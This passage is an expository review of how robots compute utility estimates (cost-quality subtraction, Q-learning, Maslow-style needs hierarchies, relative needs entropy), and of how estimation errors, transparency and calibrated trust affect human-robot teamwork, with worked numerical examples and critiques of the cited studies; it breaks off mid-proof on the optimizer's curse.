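# Robot utility estimates, transparency and trust in human-robot teams

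## What utility, transparency and trust mean in a human-robot team

A robot working in a team with people often has several options for what to do next. Many robots assign each option a number, called its utility, and choose the option with the highest number. The utility is an estimate that can be wrong, and the people on the team usually can't see it. Researchers study how this affects people's trust in the robot and the work the team gets done.

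Suppose a soldier and a ground robot are checking a street for explosives. The robot's cameras detect a bag in a doorway and a patch of disturbed earth further on. Its software gives the bag a utility score of 12 and the earth a 9, so the robot turns left towards the doorway. The soldier is more worried about the earth. She can see the robot turn, but she doesn't know that the 12 is based on a blurred image, or that the software raised the bag's score because the drive to it is short. She has a few seconds to decide whether to let the robot carry on or take over the controls.

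The 12 and the 9 are utilities. A utility is a single number for how good an action or outcome is for an agent, and the agent uses it to compare options. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, a study of how robots should divide jobs among themselves, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) let a robot calculate utility by any method, from a simple sensor reading to an elaborate plan, as long as the result is one value that can be ranked. They call these values utility estimates because the robot calculates them before it acts, from the quality it expects to achieve and the resources it expects to use. A utility means little on its own, so the soldier would have learned almost nothing from seeing "12" on a screen without the 9.

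The number comes from the robot's value system, which turns its needs, goals and perceptions into utilities and so ranks its actions. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023), a survey, describes a value system as a network that takes in sensor readings and outputs a behaviour. Weighted connections determine how strongly a given reading pushes the robot towards a given behaviour. The survey distinguishes innate values, which are present from the start, from acquired values, which develop with experience. Two robots with identical cameras can therefore rank the bag and the earth differently, and the same robot can rank them differently after a month of patrols.

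Often an action matters mainly for what it makes possible later. The standard way to handle this is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the robot, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, meaning the immediate payoff of a step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The utility of action *a* in state *s* is then

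Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

or, in words, the reward now plus the discounted average worth of wherever the action leads, provided the robot chooses well from there on. Suppose that scanning the bag from a distance costs 1 point and has an 80% chance of leading to a state worth 10, and otherwise leads to a state worth nothing. With γ at 0.9, the scan has a utility of −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. If the true chance is only 50%, the right figure is 3.5, and the robot has no way of knowing this from the formula. In a partially observable version of the process the robot can't see the state directly and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. That version is useful when part of the state is inside somebody's head, as trust is.

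Transparency is how far a person can see, or correctly infer, what a robot is doing, why, and with what expected result. The soldier can see what the robot is doing, but not why or with what expected result. Watching it more closely may not help her much. Wortham and Theodorou (2017) point out in *Robot transparency, trust and utility* that as robots' reasoning grows more complex, even their designers struggle to debug them from behaviour alone, and people without technical training find it hard to form a useful mental model. A mental model is the internal picture a person uses to predict what a system will do next.

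*Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) collects several experiments in which people formed their picture of a robot from surface features. In one, participants assumed that a robot speaking Chinese knew more about Chinese landmarks than one speaking English. In another, ratings of a robot's reliability changed with its physical appearance. The definition needs the word "correctly" because a robot can be very easy to read and still leave its teammate with the wrong idea.

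### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from a 2004 article on automation by Lee and See, who define it as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Both conditions matter, since nobody needs to trust a machine that cannot fail or whose failures are harmless. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, report that many robot studies adopt this definition, although there is little consensus among researchers. They also quote a definition of trust as a kind of reliance, but trust and reliance are better kept separate.

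Reliance is the behavior of accepting the robot's advice or leaving it in control, and it can differ greatly from a person's attitude toward the robot. Ososky and colleagues give two military examples. A soldier might always send the robot to a bomb, however confident she is of disarming it herself, because otherwise she would have to approach the bomb. An observer who sees her send the robot can't conclude that she trusts it. On patrol among civilians, where goals compete and conditions are uncertain, the same soldier might take the lead and keep the robot behind her. Even in ordinary conditions, reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust. Earlier research on automation found that people tend to hand over a task when their trust in the system exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves.

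A person can trust a robot's ability, meaning that it has the hardware and software for the job and will do it reliably, or its intention, meaning that it is not deceptive and works for the team's benefit. Ososky and colleagues note that either kind of trust can exist without the other. The distinction roughly fits the two ways a robot's utilities can let a team down. Misjudging the bag because of a blurred image is a problem of ability. If the robot judges the bag perfectly but gives more weight to speed and less to safety than the soldier does, the problem is closer to one of intention, even though the robot deceives nobody.

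Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the robot can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on the robot for things it does badly, and too little leads to disuse, where they leave a capable robot idle. Ososky and colleagues therefore argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust. The appropriate level may be quite modest. They cite a 2005 review by Carlson and Murphy, which put the time between failures for unmanned ground vehicles at 6 to 20 hours, not counting repairs. Such a robot is still useful if people know which jobs to give it. Trust therefore needs to be calibrated task by task. The soldier can't use a single overall level of trust, even one that is accurate on average, to decide whether to believe this particular value of 12.

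People's trust in a robot also doesn't depend only on its actual reliability. Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang gave participants a diagnostic aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 80% partway through. These participants rated its reliability lower than others who had used an 80% reliable aid all along. The obvious explanation is that people lose trust easily and regain it slowly. Ososky and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants had no good way to adjust because they didn't know that the aid had changed or why. The result fits both explanations, but a separate study by Lee and colleagues gives some support to the second. In that study, robots' errors damaged people's ratings of their service less when people had been warned of the robots' limitations beforehand.

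### From the robot's number to the team's result

Utility estimates, transparency and trust form a causal chain. The robot computes a utility estimate, which contains some error, and conveys part of that estimate to the person through a display, an explanation or just its movement. What the person learns changes their trust in the robot, which affects how much they rely on it, and their reliance affects how well the team performs.

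An effect can stop at any of these links. If the bag's true utility is 11 rather than 12, the error makes no difference, because the bag still ranks above the earth. If it is 8, the robot is heading for the wrong place. A display that showed the soldier the ranking without the quality of the image would give her no reason to doubt the ranking. Even if she did doubt it, she might send the robot in because she had no better option. She might also make the right decision about the robot and still get a bad result, because the bag only had some probability of being the target.

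People also trust a robot more when it performs well, and Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe a strong correlation between trust and the robot's performance. Researchers have used this correlation to build some models that calculate trust from performance and others that calculate the performance of the collaboration from trust. Finding high trust in successful teams therefore doesn't show that the trust produced the success. Testing that requires changing one factor, such as the display, while holding the rest fixed.

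A robot's value system contains reward weights, the numbers that set how much goals such as safety and speed count. Even if the robot makes no error, these weights may differ from the ones a teammate would choose. The robot's estimate of 12 would then be accurate by its own weights, and a better camera would only make the robot more confident in an estimate the soldier disagrees with. Either the robot's weights have to move towards hers, or she has to know what they are.

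### Where the link between utility, transparency and trust comes from

Yang's survey, which first appeared in 2023 and has since been revised, discusses utility, transparency and trust together in one passage of its introduction. It claims that robots' utility estimates are inexact, that utility, transparency and trust have complex relationships, and that recognising the utility of robots improves how people and robots perform together. Each claim has a citation, but the citations vary widely in strength.

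The claim that utility estimates are inexact is sound. Yang cites a 2003 conference paper by Gerkey and Matarić and a 2019 paper he wrote with colleagues. Gerkey and Matarić make the same point in their 2004 article, where they attribute the inexactness to sensor noise, general uncertainty and environmental change, whatever method of calculation the robot uses. The survey repeats these causes and adds mission cost and strategy rewards. The additions are a little odd, because cost is one of the things a robot has to estimate rather than a cause of error in its estimates. Gerkey and Matarić state the inexactness as an unavoidable fact about working with several robots and don't measure it at that point. They analyse how robots share out tasks, and they don't discuss a human teammate's trust in that argument.

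To support its claim that the relationships are complex, Yang's survey cites Wortham and Theodorou, who did find this in the literature. But Yang writes that the relationship depends on "individual purposes", while Wortham and Theodorou, who have settings outside industry particularly in mind, write that it depends on "the application and purpose of the robot". If the effect of transparency depends on what the robot is for, a designer can choose one display for bomb disposal and another for a care home, whereas two soldiers with the same robot might need different displays if the effect depends on each individual's purposes.

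The meaning of "utility" also seems to shift. Wortham and Theodorou ask how transparency affects trust and utility, and by utility they seem to mean how useful the robot is to people. Showing someone a robot's reasoning can plausibly make the robot more useful to them, but it doesn't by itself change the utility the robot has calculated. Applying a finding about usefulness to utility estimates therefore requires further evidence.

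The same mistake weakens the claim about teamwork even more. Yang writes that "recognizing the utility of robots will increase interest in group understanding" and improve performance in tasks, citing *Managing workload in human–robot interaction* (Prewett, Johnson and colleagues, 2010). The source appears to be a sentence in that paper's introduction, which says that "In recognition of the utility for robots, there has been an increased interest" in understanding and improving the way people work with them. Here the recognition is the research community's, the utility is the usefulness of robots for dangerous jobs, and the interest is scientific. The sentence gives a reason for studying the subject, not evidence that a team does better when its human members know how its robot values its options.

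The review's design does not supply that evidence either. Prewett and colleagues sorted experiments into ten categories by what the experimenters had varied, such as video frame rate, control delay, the camera's field of view, the number of robots per operator and the reliability of the automation. None of these categories covers showing the operator a robot's utilities. Their seven outcome categories also leave out trust, though at least one of the experiments they list measured it.

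The review does show that the information an operator receives, and the form it comes in, affects performance. Higher frame rates generally made operators faster and more accurate. In most of the studies that compared the two, a constant delay did less harm than a variable one, and operators who knew about the delay and had trained with it were more likely to adapt. These findings about delay lend some support to the idea that people cope better with a robot whose limits they can anticipate. But Prewett and colleagues also conclude that the load on the operator's eyes is typically what limits performance, and in most of their studies people found targets faster when the scene contained less detail. Displaying a utility gives the soldier one more thing to look at, and the distraction could outweigh the benefit. Finding out whether it helps requires experiments that show people the robot's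 estimates or goals and measure the team's performance.

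## How a robot puts a utility on its actions

A robot can calculate an action's utility by subtracting its cost from its benefit, by learning from the rewards that past actions earned, or by checking how well the robot's needs are met. The method determines what can be explained to a teammate. A display could show a benefit and a cost separately, but a learned utility may not break down into parts.

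### Subtracting cost from quality

Gerkey and Matarić use the subtraction. The utility of task T for robot R is

U(R, T) = Q(R, T) − C(R, T) if R can do T and Q is greater than C, and 0 otherwise

where Q is the expected quality and C the expected cost. The two have to share a scale, although one might be the accuracy of a map and the other the battery power needed to drive around making it. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy a unit of power is worth, and the formula is no help with that.

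In Gerkey and Matarić's example, robot A can do a task with quality 20 at cost 10, and robot B can do it with quality 15 at cost 5. Both utilities are 10, so a method that divides up tasks should treat the robots as equally good choices, but a person might well prefer one. If the task is finding a bomb, a soldier would probably want the higher quality and accept the extra cost, but at the end of a long patrol with no spare batteries, she might prefer robot B. To make that choice, she needs to see quality and cost separately. A utility of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the robot is unable to do the task or that the task costs too much at the moment, and a fresh battery would fix only the second problem.

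When several robots share out work, they compare their utilities in a table. Suppose two ground robots reach the street and each can inspect either the bag or the disturbed earth:

| | Bag | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 9 |
| Robot B | 9 | 0 |

Robot B would inspect the earth with quality 6 at cost 8, and the formula turns the resulting −2 into a zero.

The obvious procedure, called "greedy", is to find the highest number in the table, give that robot that task, cross both out and repeat. Here it sends robot A to the bag and leaves robot B with the earth, for a total of 10, whereas swapping the tasks gives 9 + 9 = 18. Gerkey and Matarić report that the greedy total is never less than half of the best possible total, and in this example it is only slightly more than half. They add that, anecdotally, the procedure works extremely well on typical robot problems.

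A central computer can find the best assignment with the Hungarian method, a 1955 algorithm for matching workers to jobs. Gerkey and Matarić used it to match 300 robots to 300 tasks in less than a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III processor. The robots can also find the best assignment by auction, usually with fewer messages. Each task has a price, and each robot picks the task for which its utility minus the price is highest. When both prices are zero, both robots pick the bag, so the bag's price rises. Once it passes 1, robot A switches to the earth, which has a utility of 9 for it and a price of zero. Robot B keeps the bag as long as the bag's price stays below 9. The robots now pick different tasks, and their total utility is 18.

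Robot A rated the bag higher than the earth, but drove to the earth because robot B was no use there. Someone watching would naturally conclude that A rated the earth higher. In a team of robots, then, people can't reliably infer a robot's utilities from its movements, even when the robot calculates them perfectly.

Each task can also have a priority that multiplies its utility. The soldier's lone robot gave the bag a utility of 12 and the earth a utility of 9. If she could set the earth's priority to 2 and leave the bag's at 1, the robot would compare 12 with 18 and choose the earth instead. She wouldn't need to know how the robot had calculated either utility.

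Robots usually have to repeat the whole procedure as conditions change. *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, a project page on the same research, notes that an assignment computed only once starts out optimal and then gets worse. Robot football players commonly reconsider their roles about ten times a second, and one team's designers made it harder for two players to swap roles because they were swapping too often. A human teammate would struggle to follow reassignments at close to that rate.

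Anything the designers leave out of the calculation has no effect on the ranking. Gerkey and Matarić warn that the results can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic" if the missing item matters to the team's performance. If a robot's calculation includes battery power but not the minutes a soldier spends standing in the open, the robot would rate a slow approach favorably.

### Chance, risk and experience

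Quality and cost are expected values, usually taken over several possible outcomes. The standard calculation multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. Two robots can assign the same probability to every outcome and still choose different actions if they treat risk differently.

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, built simulated drones with this property. For an outcome worth o, a drone's utility was

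U(o) = (1 − e^(−c × o)) / c

where a positive c makes the drone cautious and a negative c makes it seek risk. They set c at 0.8 for the cautious drones and −0.2 for the risk-seeking ones. Suppose a drone can photograph 2 targets for certain in clear weather, or try for 4 in a thunderstorm, where the more capable drones in the study succeeded 66% of the time. For the cautious drone the clear location has a utility of 1.00 and the storm 0.79, so it stays in the clear. The risk-seeking drone gets 2.46 and 4.04 and flies into the storm. The numbers are not comparable between drones either. Two certain targets are worth 1.00 to one drone and 2.46 to the other, and a person who saw both figures side by side might wrongly conclude that the second drone expected to find more.

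The robot needs a probability of success to calculate these utilities. The street robot assumed an 80% chance of success when it gave scanning the bag a utility of 6.2. If the true chance was 50%, the utility should have been 3.5. A robot that learns from experience can correct this kind of mistake without estimating the probability.

It does so by learning a value function, which assigns each state, or each action in a state, the total reward the robot can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. Yang's survey gives the two common update rules. The rule for states is

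V(s) ← V(s) + α × [R + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

and the rule for actions, known as Q-learning, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the state it is now in, and γ is the discount factor. After each step, the robot adds the reward to the discounted value of the new state and moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap it closes.

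Suppose the robot's old estimate for the scan is 6.2 and α is 0.1, with the same cost and payoff as before. After a success, the comparison figure is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the robot raises its estimate by a tenth of the difference, to 6.38. After a failure, the comparison figure is −1, and the estimate drops to 5.48. If successes and failures are equally common, the estimate falls by 0.27 on average at the first scan and eventually fluctuates around the correct value of 3.5. After ten scans it still averages about 4.4. A higher learning rate would bring the estimate close to 3.5 faster but make it fluctuate more. With α at 0.5, a single failure lowers the estimate from 6.2 to 2.6.

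Ten scans are easy to run in a simulator, but ten suspicious bags are a lot for a robot to come across in real use. Learning also makes the robot less transparent. A robot that calculated 6.2 from a probability could show its teammate the 80%, and she might know that 80% was too optimistic. A robot that learned 6.2 by this rule has no stored probability to show her.

The learned utility also depends on what the designers count as a reward. Yang's survey divides rewards into extrinsic ones, such as those modelled on hunger, thirst and fear, and intrinsic ones, such as novelty, curiosity and progress in learning. SAIL, an early robot in the survey, had a value system based on novelty and learned to attend to striking sights and ignore unimportant ones. A patrol robot with a similar reward might give a doorway a high utility partly because the doorway was new to it, and its teammate would have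 little reason to guess this.

### Needs in order of priority

Subtraction and learning both leave it to the designer to decide what is good for the robot. Yang (2023), in *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems*, proposes a general answer modelled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, in which people have to meet their most basic needs before higher ones motivate them. The robot's hierarchy has five levels:

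1. Safety needs cover features such as collision detection and fault detection, which protect the robot, the people around it and other friendly robots.
2. Basic needs keep the robot running, and include its energy level and its communication links.
3. Capability needs concern what the robot can do, including its computing power, its physical functions and its resources.
4. Teaming needs concern what the robot contributes to its team.
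5. Learning needs concern the skills it acquires to do the task better, for instance by reinforcement learning.

*Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (2020) applies the same order to rescue robots and argues that the lowest level must guarantee human safety, since the robots work with and rescue people. In *Self-Adaptive Swarm System (SASS)* (2021), the teaming level of a rescue mission is the number of victims or valuable items the group saves in a limited time.

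Each level is an expected value. The robot multiplies the utility of every feature on that level by the feature's probability and adds up the products. For the safety level this gives

N(safety) = Σ S_i × P(S_i | X, T)

and for the basic level

N(basic) = Σ B_i × P(B_i | X, T, N(safety))

S_i and B_i are the utilities of the individual features, T is the robot's task, and X is its state, made up of what it perceives and the information it receives from other robots. The upright bar means "given", so the probabilities on the basic level depend on the result for the safety level, those on the capability level on the result for the basic level, and so on up to learning.

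Suppose that working obstacle detection has a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.9, and fault-free hardware has a utility of 5 and a probability of 0.8. The safety level is then 9 + 4 = 13. On the basic level, having enough battery for the trip has a utility of 8 and a probability of 0.75, and keeping the radio link has a utility of 4 and a probability of 0.5, so the level is 6 + 2 = 8. Dust then gets into the laser scanner and lowers the probability of working obstacle detection to 0.4, so the safety level falls to 4 + 4 = 8. The robot now has to drive more slowly and will use more power on the way. Although the battery's charge hasn't changed, the probability that it lasts the trip might fall to 0.5, which would lower the basic level to 4 + 2 = 6.

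Yang writes that a robot has to satisfy "a certain amount" of one level before it moves to the next, but the equations contain no threshold. They also don't specify how a safety level of 8 rather than 13 should change the probabilities above it (the 0.5 was a guess). The five results stay separate, as entries in a matrix of needs. Gerkey and Matarić's definition requires a single value for ranking options, so the robot needs some other way to turn the levels into a choice.

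One solution is to keep the order strict. In a rescue simulation that used the hierarchy, any robot whose battery or health fell below 30% had to go to a rest position and recharge for 30 seconds, whatever else it could have been doing. A strict order prevents the robot from trading safety for a big enough reward, and a fixed threshold is easy for a teammate to learn. The drawback is that a robot at 29% leaves even if it's next to a victim.

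In *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* (2024), the robot's reward is a weighted sum of current utilities, with one weight for each category of need. Suppose an action has a utility of 4 for safety, 10 for energy and 5 for the team. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The weights depend on the robot's state, so when its battery runs low they might shift to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The same action would then have a reward of 1.2 + 6 + 0.5 = 7.7. The weights are also partly random. Because they change, a teammate who worked out the robot's safety weight in the morning could be wrong about it by the afternoon.

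*Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024) tests this kind of learning in VIZDoom, a video-game testbed, and reports better performance than four established learning algorithms. This is evidence that an agent can learn with weighted needs, but a video game can't show whether the weights would suit a human teammate.

The 2023 paper on the hierarchy has less experimental support than its title suggests. Its method breaks a complicated movement into simpler ones that depend on each other, with examples from a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid. The simpler movements are not levels of need, so the results don't show whether the five levels are the right ones or in the right order, though the method may well be a good way to train a robot to walk. The contents of the levels also vary between papers. The 2023 paper lists a robot's health under capability,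 while in the rescue simulation it is part of safety.

### Trust as similarity of needs

If every robot has a set of needs, it's possible to compare two robots by their needs. *How Can Robots Trust Each Other For Better Cooperation?* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2021) turns this comparison into a measure of trust called relative needs entropy. The closer two robots' needs are, the more they are supposed to trust each other.

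The measure first converts each robot's needs into shares. With n_k as the robot's value for need k and w_k as that need's weight, the share is

D_k = n_k × w_k / Σ (n_k × w_k)

so the shares always add up to 1. The measure then applies relative entropy, a standard quantity from information theory for how far one distribution is from another:

T(R1‖R2) = Σ D1_k × log(D1_k / D2_k)

The result is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Yang and Parasuraman call it the trust value, which is confusing, because a higher value means less trust.

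In their example, three robots have values for safety, energy and health, and the weights for these needs are 6, 4 and 2. Robot R1 has the values 86, 120 and 30. Multiplying by the weights gives 516, 480 and 60, which add up to 1,056, so its shares are 0.489, 0.455 and 0.057. The same steps for the other two robots give:

| Robot | Safety, energy, health | Shares | Distance from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
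| R2 | 20, 30, 10 | 0.462, 0.462, 0.077 | 0.0037 |
| R3 | 80, 115, 25 | 0.485, 0.465, 0.051 | 0.0005 |

For R2, the three terms of the sum are 0.02788, −0.00694 and −0.01721. R2 is about seven times as far from R1 as R3 is, so R1 trusts R3 more.

Relative entropy usually changes when the two distributions swap places, so Yang and Parasuraman emphasize that one robot can trust another more than the other trusts it, as happens with people. Their numerical example doesn't support this, though. They compare two groups of robots, get 0.0007 in one direction and 0.0094 in the other, and describe this as a significantly higher level of trust on one side. But before calculating, they cut the shares to two decimal places, so the shares no longer add up to 1. They also switch from natural logarithms to base 10. With the full shares and natural logarithms, the results are 0.0095 and 0.0094, which makes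 trust almost exactly mutual in this example.

Yang and Parasuraman then tested the measure as a way of forming teams. They simulated a rescue after a nuclear leak in a game engine, with six carriers, four suppliers and two observers. The robots had to split into two groups of six, each with three carriers, two suppliers and an observer. One group took an easy task and the other a hard one, which was further away and had more debris and radiation. The grouping program looked for the split that made the two groups as different as possible, and sent the group with more internal trust to the hard task. The robots regrouped after every round.

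The comparison methods grouped the robots by distance to the task, by battery level, or by health, with distance as a tie-breaker. Each method ran for ten trials of ten minutes, using the same ten sets of starting battery and health levels. Grouping by needs rescued the most in total, did best on the hard task, and used less energy and health per rescue. It did worse on the easy task, where sending the nearest robots was highly effective.

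Ten trials per method is a small number, and Yang and Parasuraman don't report a statistical test. The bigger problem is that the methods used different information. The needs measure used seven quantities for each robot: health, speed, sensing range, energy, rescue resources, carrying capacity and observing range. The others used one or two. Grouping by needs may have performed best because similar robots work well together, or just because seven quantities describe a robot better than one or two. Testing a method that added up the same seven quantities and sent the robots with the highest totals to the hard task would have helped separate these explanations.

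### Similar needs and competence

The measure converts needs into shares, so it ignores their size. A fourth robot with the values 43, 60 and 15, exactly half of R1's, would have the same shares as R1 and a distance of zero. R1 should therefore trust this half-depleted robot completely, and more than it trusts the nearly healthy R3. It should also completely trust a robot with a hundredth of its safety, energy and health. Yang and Parasuraman write that their method gathers robots with "similar higher capabilities", but nothing in the formula favours higher ones. The simulation may have partly hidden this. A robot's speed and sensing range fell with its health but its carrying capacity apparently didn't, so a worn-out robot had different shares from a fresh one.

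The measure also works poorly for robots that are useful because they're different. In the simulation, observers had no carrying capacity and no rescue resources. Calculating the distance from a carrier to an observer therefore means dividing by zero. The formula treats the result as infinite, which would mean that carriers don't trust observers at all. Yet a group without an observer lost 30% of its speed. The program must have handled this case in a way the published formula doesn't specify. The groups stayed workable because each had to contain all three types of robot. Gerkey and Matarić's approach addresses the problem more directly by assigning a utility to the whole group. A group that lacks a device the task requires scores zero, however good its members are individually.

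It's also unclear how the seven quantities relate to needs. Yang and Parasuraman take a small distance to mean that two robots' motivations are aligned, but speed, battery level and carrying capacity describe a robot's condition and hardware. They come from the three lowest levels of the hierarchy, which don't include teaming, the level closest to a motive for cooperating. Two identical drones with opposite attitudes to risk, like those of Xie and colleagues, could have a distance of zero and still choose to fly to different places.

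The measure may still be useful for sorting robots, but "trust" is a strange name for it. In the usual definition, which Yang and Parasuraman quote, trust is an attitude towards an agent that might fail and cause harm. Their formula doesn't include the chance of failure, the possible harm, or the robot's past performance. A robot that failed at nine of its last ten tasks gets the same score as one that succeeded at all ten, provided their current values match.

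People use this kind of information. Xie and colleagues recruited 400 participants online to decide whether to let a drone act on its own or lose points by taking over the controls. The drones differed in capability and in how much risk they took. Participants watched a drone search for targets in five scenarios, then decided whether to trust it with mapping and firefighting, where they didn't see any results. Their estimates of the drone's capability and intention correlated strongly with how much they said they trusted it. But their stated trust wasn't enough to predict whether they would hand over a new task, which also depended on those estimates.

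Some participants believed that another person was controlling the drone, although the same software made the decisions. They reported significantly more trust than the others but didn't always delegate more. If people's own trust ratings don't reliably predict what they will do, a similarity score calculated by a robot probably won't either. At best, a person might infer something about a robot's intentions from their similar needs, but she would still have to judge its competence separately.

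Nobody appears to have published a test of the needs hierarchy or relative needs entropy with human participants by October 2026. Yang's survey lists trials of the hierarchy in simulations and on the Robotarium, a testbed of small real robots. It leaves open how to combine human and robot needs in a single utility mechanism. To apply relative needs entropy to the soldier and her robot, someone would first have to write her needs as a list of numbers on the same scale as the robot's battery level and carrying capacity. It isn't obvious what those numbers would be, or that she would agree they described her needs.

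## Why utility estimates are inexact and what the errors do

The street robot's utility of 12 for the bag might come from an expected quality of 16 minus an expected cost of 4, and either figure could be wrong. Gerkey and Matarić attribute such errors to sensor noise, general uncertainty and environmental change, each of which would shift the estimate in a different way.

Suppose that each metre of driving lowers the utility by 0.1 points and the bag is 40 metres away. If the robot's laser range-finder reads 35 metres one moment and 44 the next, the estimated utility falls from 12.5 to 11.6. Errors like these usually fall on both sides of the true distance, so the robot can reduce them by averaging its readings. Averaging four independent readings halves the typical error.

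General uncertainty is about things the robot can't settle by reading the same sensor again, such as its exact position. Many robots keep a probability for each place they might be. Gerkey and Matarić suggest that such a robot could reasonably measure its distance to a target from the centre of mass of those probabilities, which is its average position. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be 20 metres west or 20 metres east of the bag. Its average position is then at the bag, so the calculated distance and driving cost are both zero, although the robot has 20 metres to drive in either case. This makes the utility 2 points too high. The shortcut can understate the expected distance but never overstate it, so its errors don't cancel out over many tasks the way noise does.

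A correct estimate can become wrong if the environment changes after the robot calculates it. If a truck parks across the street and forces a 60-metre detour, the bag's utility drops from 12 to 6, but the robot keeps using 12 until it recalculates.

Gerkey and Matarić take all these errors as given. They assume that engineers have already made the robots' sensing and control as reliable as they can, and that a method for dividing up tasks can't improve on that. So they call an allocation "optimal" only in the sense that no other allocation has a higher total estimated utility, given the information in the system, errors included.

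The two robots got their best total, 18, by sending robot A to the earth and robot B to the bag. Suppose there was mud on robot B's camera, and its true utility for the bag was 0 instead of 9. The allocation was then worth only 9, and swapping the robots would have been better, at 10. The original allocation was still optimal by Gerkey and Matarić's definition. That definition lets researchers compare methods without counting sensor errors against them, but a soldier who hears the word "optimal" would probably think it guarantees the best result. She may have seen the mud, but what she knows isn't part of the system's information unless she has some way to enter it.

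### Factors left out of the calculation

Relevant factors that the calculation omits, such as the time a soldier spends in the open, cause a different kind of error. Gerkey and Matarić call these factors "externalities", a term from economics. The error is in the same direction every time, and a better sensor doesn't reduce it. An error range attached to the 12 wouldn't cover it either, because the range only describes quantities the robot calculates.

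A system that divides work between a person and a robot can fail if it has no estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed at each step. In an experiment reported in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), eighteen participants each shared a household task with a robot, such as assembling a toy car or packing a gift box, and worked with two systems for dividing up the steps. One system used a large language model that had a list of the robot's skills but no such estimate. On the gift box task, it told the robot to put on the lid in four trials and to cut tape in two. The robot could do neither, and all six trials failed.

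The other system, MICoBot, used estimates, learned in a simulator, of how long the robot would take on each step and how likely it was to fail. It completed 78% of whole tasks, against 28% for the language model. The language model's lack of these estimates can't explain the whole gap, because MICoBot also negotiated with people and got them to do 40% of the steps instead of 18%. But when Yu and colleagues recalculated the language model's results as if the robot's skills had worked perfectly and people had always helped, its success rate rose only to 33%. Most of its failures therefore seem to have come from giving steps to the wrong partner.

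### When an error changes the choice

An error in a utility has no effect on what a team does unless it changes the best assignment. Liu and Shell (2010), in *Assessing Optimal Assignment under Uncertainty*, extended the Hungarian method to find out when this happens. For every pair of a robot and a task, their algorithm calculates the range within which the utility can vary while the best assignment stays the same. Suppose the two robots' utilities are closer together than before:

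| | Bag | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 9 | 6 |
| Robot B | 7 | 5 |

Sending robot A to the bag and robot B to the earth gives 14, and the swap gives 13. The best assignment leads by 1, so robot A's utility for the bag can fall from 9 to 8 before the two assignments tie, and it can rise by any amount. For a pair that the robots didn't choose, the limit is on increases instead. Robot B's utility for the bag can fall by any amount, but if it rises above 8, the swap becomes better. In a larger table the margins differ from pair to pair, because some pairs have a good substitute and others don't. In the earlier table the best assignment led by 8, so it took a large change, such as the one caused by a muddy camera, to overturn it.

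If we know how large the errors tend to be, we can use the safe range to calculate the probability that the assignment stays optimal. Suppose the error in robot A's utility estimate of 9 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The true value then has about a 31% chance of falling below 8, so the assignment has about a 69% chance of staying optimal.

The 31% applies when the other utilities are exact. If all four in the table have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the error in the lead has a standard deviation of 4, and the swap is better about 40% of the time. Liu and Shell therefore also analyze sets of utilities that vary together. This calculation is slower, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of robots instead of the third.

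Even when the chance of a wrong assignment is 40%, the loss may be small. If robot A's true utility for the bag is 7.5, the team loses only half a point by not swapping. When only that utility is uncertain, a wrong assignment loses the team about 1.3 points on average, out of a total of 13. Errors mostly reverse the order of options that were almost equally good. The exceptions are large errors, such as the detour around the truck, and omitted factors, which can hide a big difference.

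Liu and Shell tested the method in simulation and on physical robots that divided several destinations among themselves while unsure of their own positions. The trials examined the robots' allocations, not a human teammate's judgement of them. The method could help decide when a robot needs a better position fix. If the utility stays within the safe range for every position the robot might be in, stopping to measure again won't change where it goes.

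### Why the winning number tends to be too high

Even if the errors in a robot's utility estimates average zero for every option, they don't average zero for the option it picks. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and analysed it for decisions in general.

Suppose the bag and the earth are both truly worth 10, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The robot picks the option with the higher estimate, so it tends to pick one it has overestimated. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two estimates is 10 in the long run. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.83, and the average size of a normal error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average gap is about 2.26. The higher estimate is therefore 10 + 1.13, or about 11.1,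 on average. A robot that reports this estimate will overstate the true value by about 1.1 points on average, although neither estimate was biased.

The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and compare it with the option that is truly best:

1. The truly best option is worth at least as much as the winner. Subtracting its true value from the winner's estimate therefore leaves no more than subtracting the winner's own true value.
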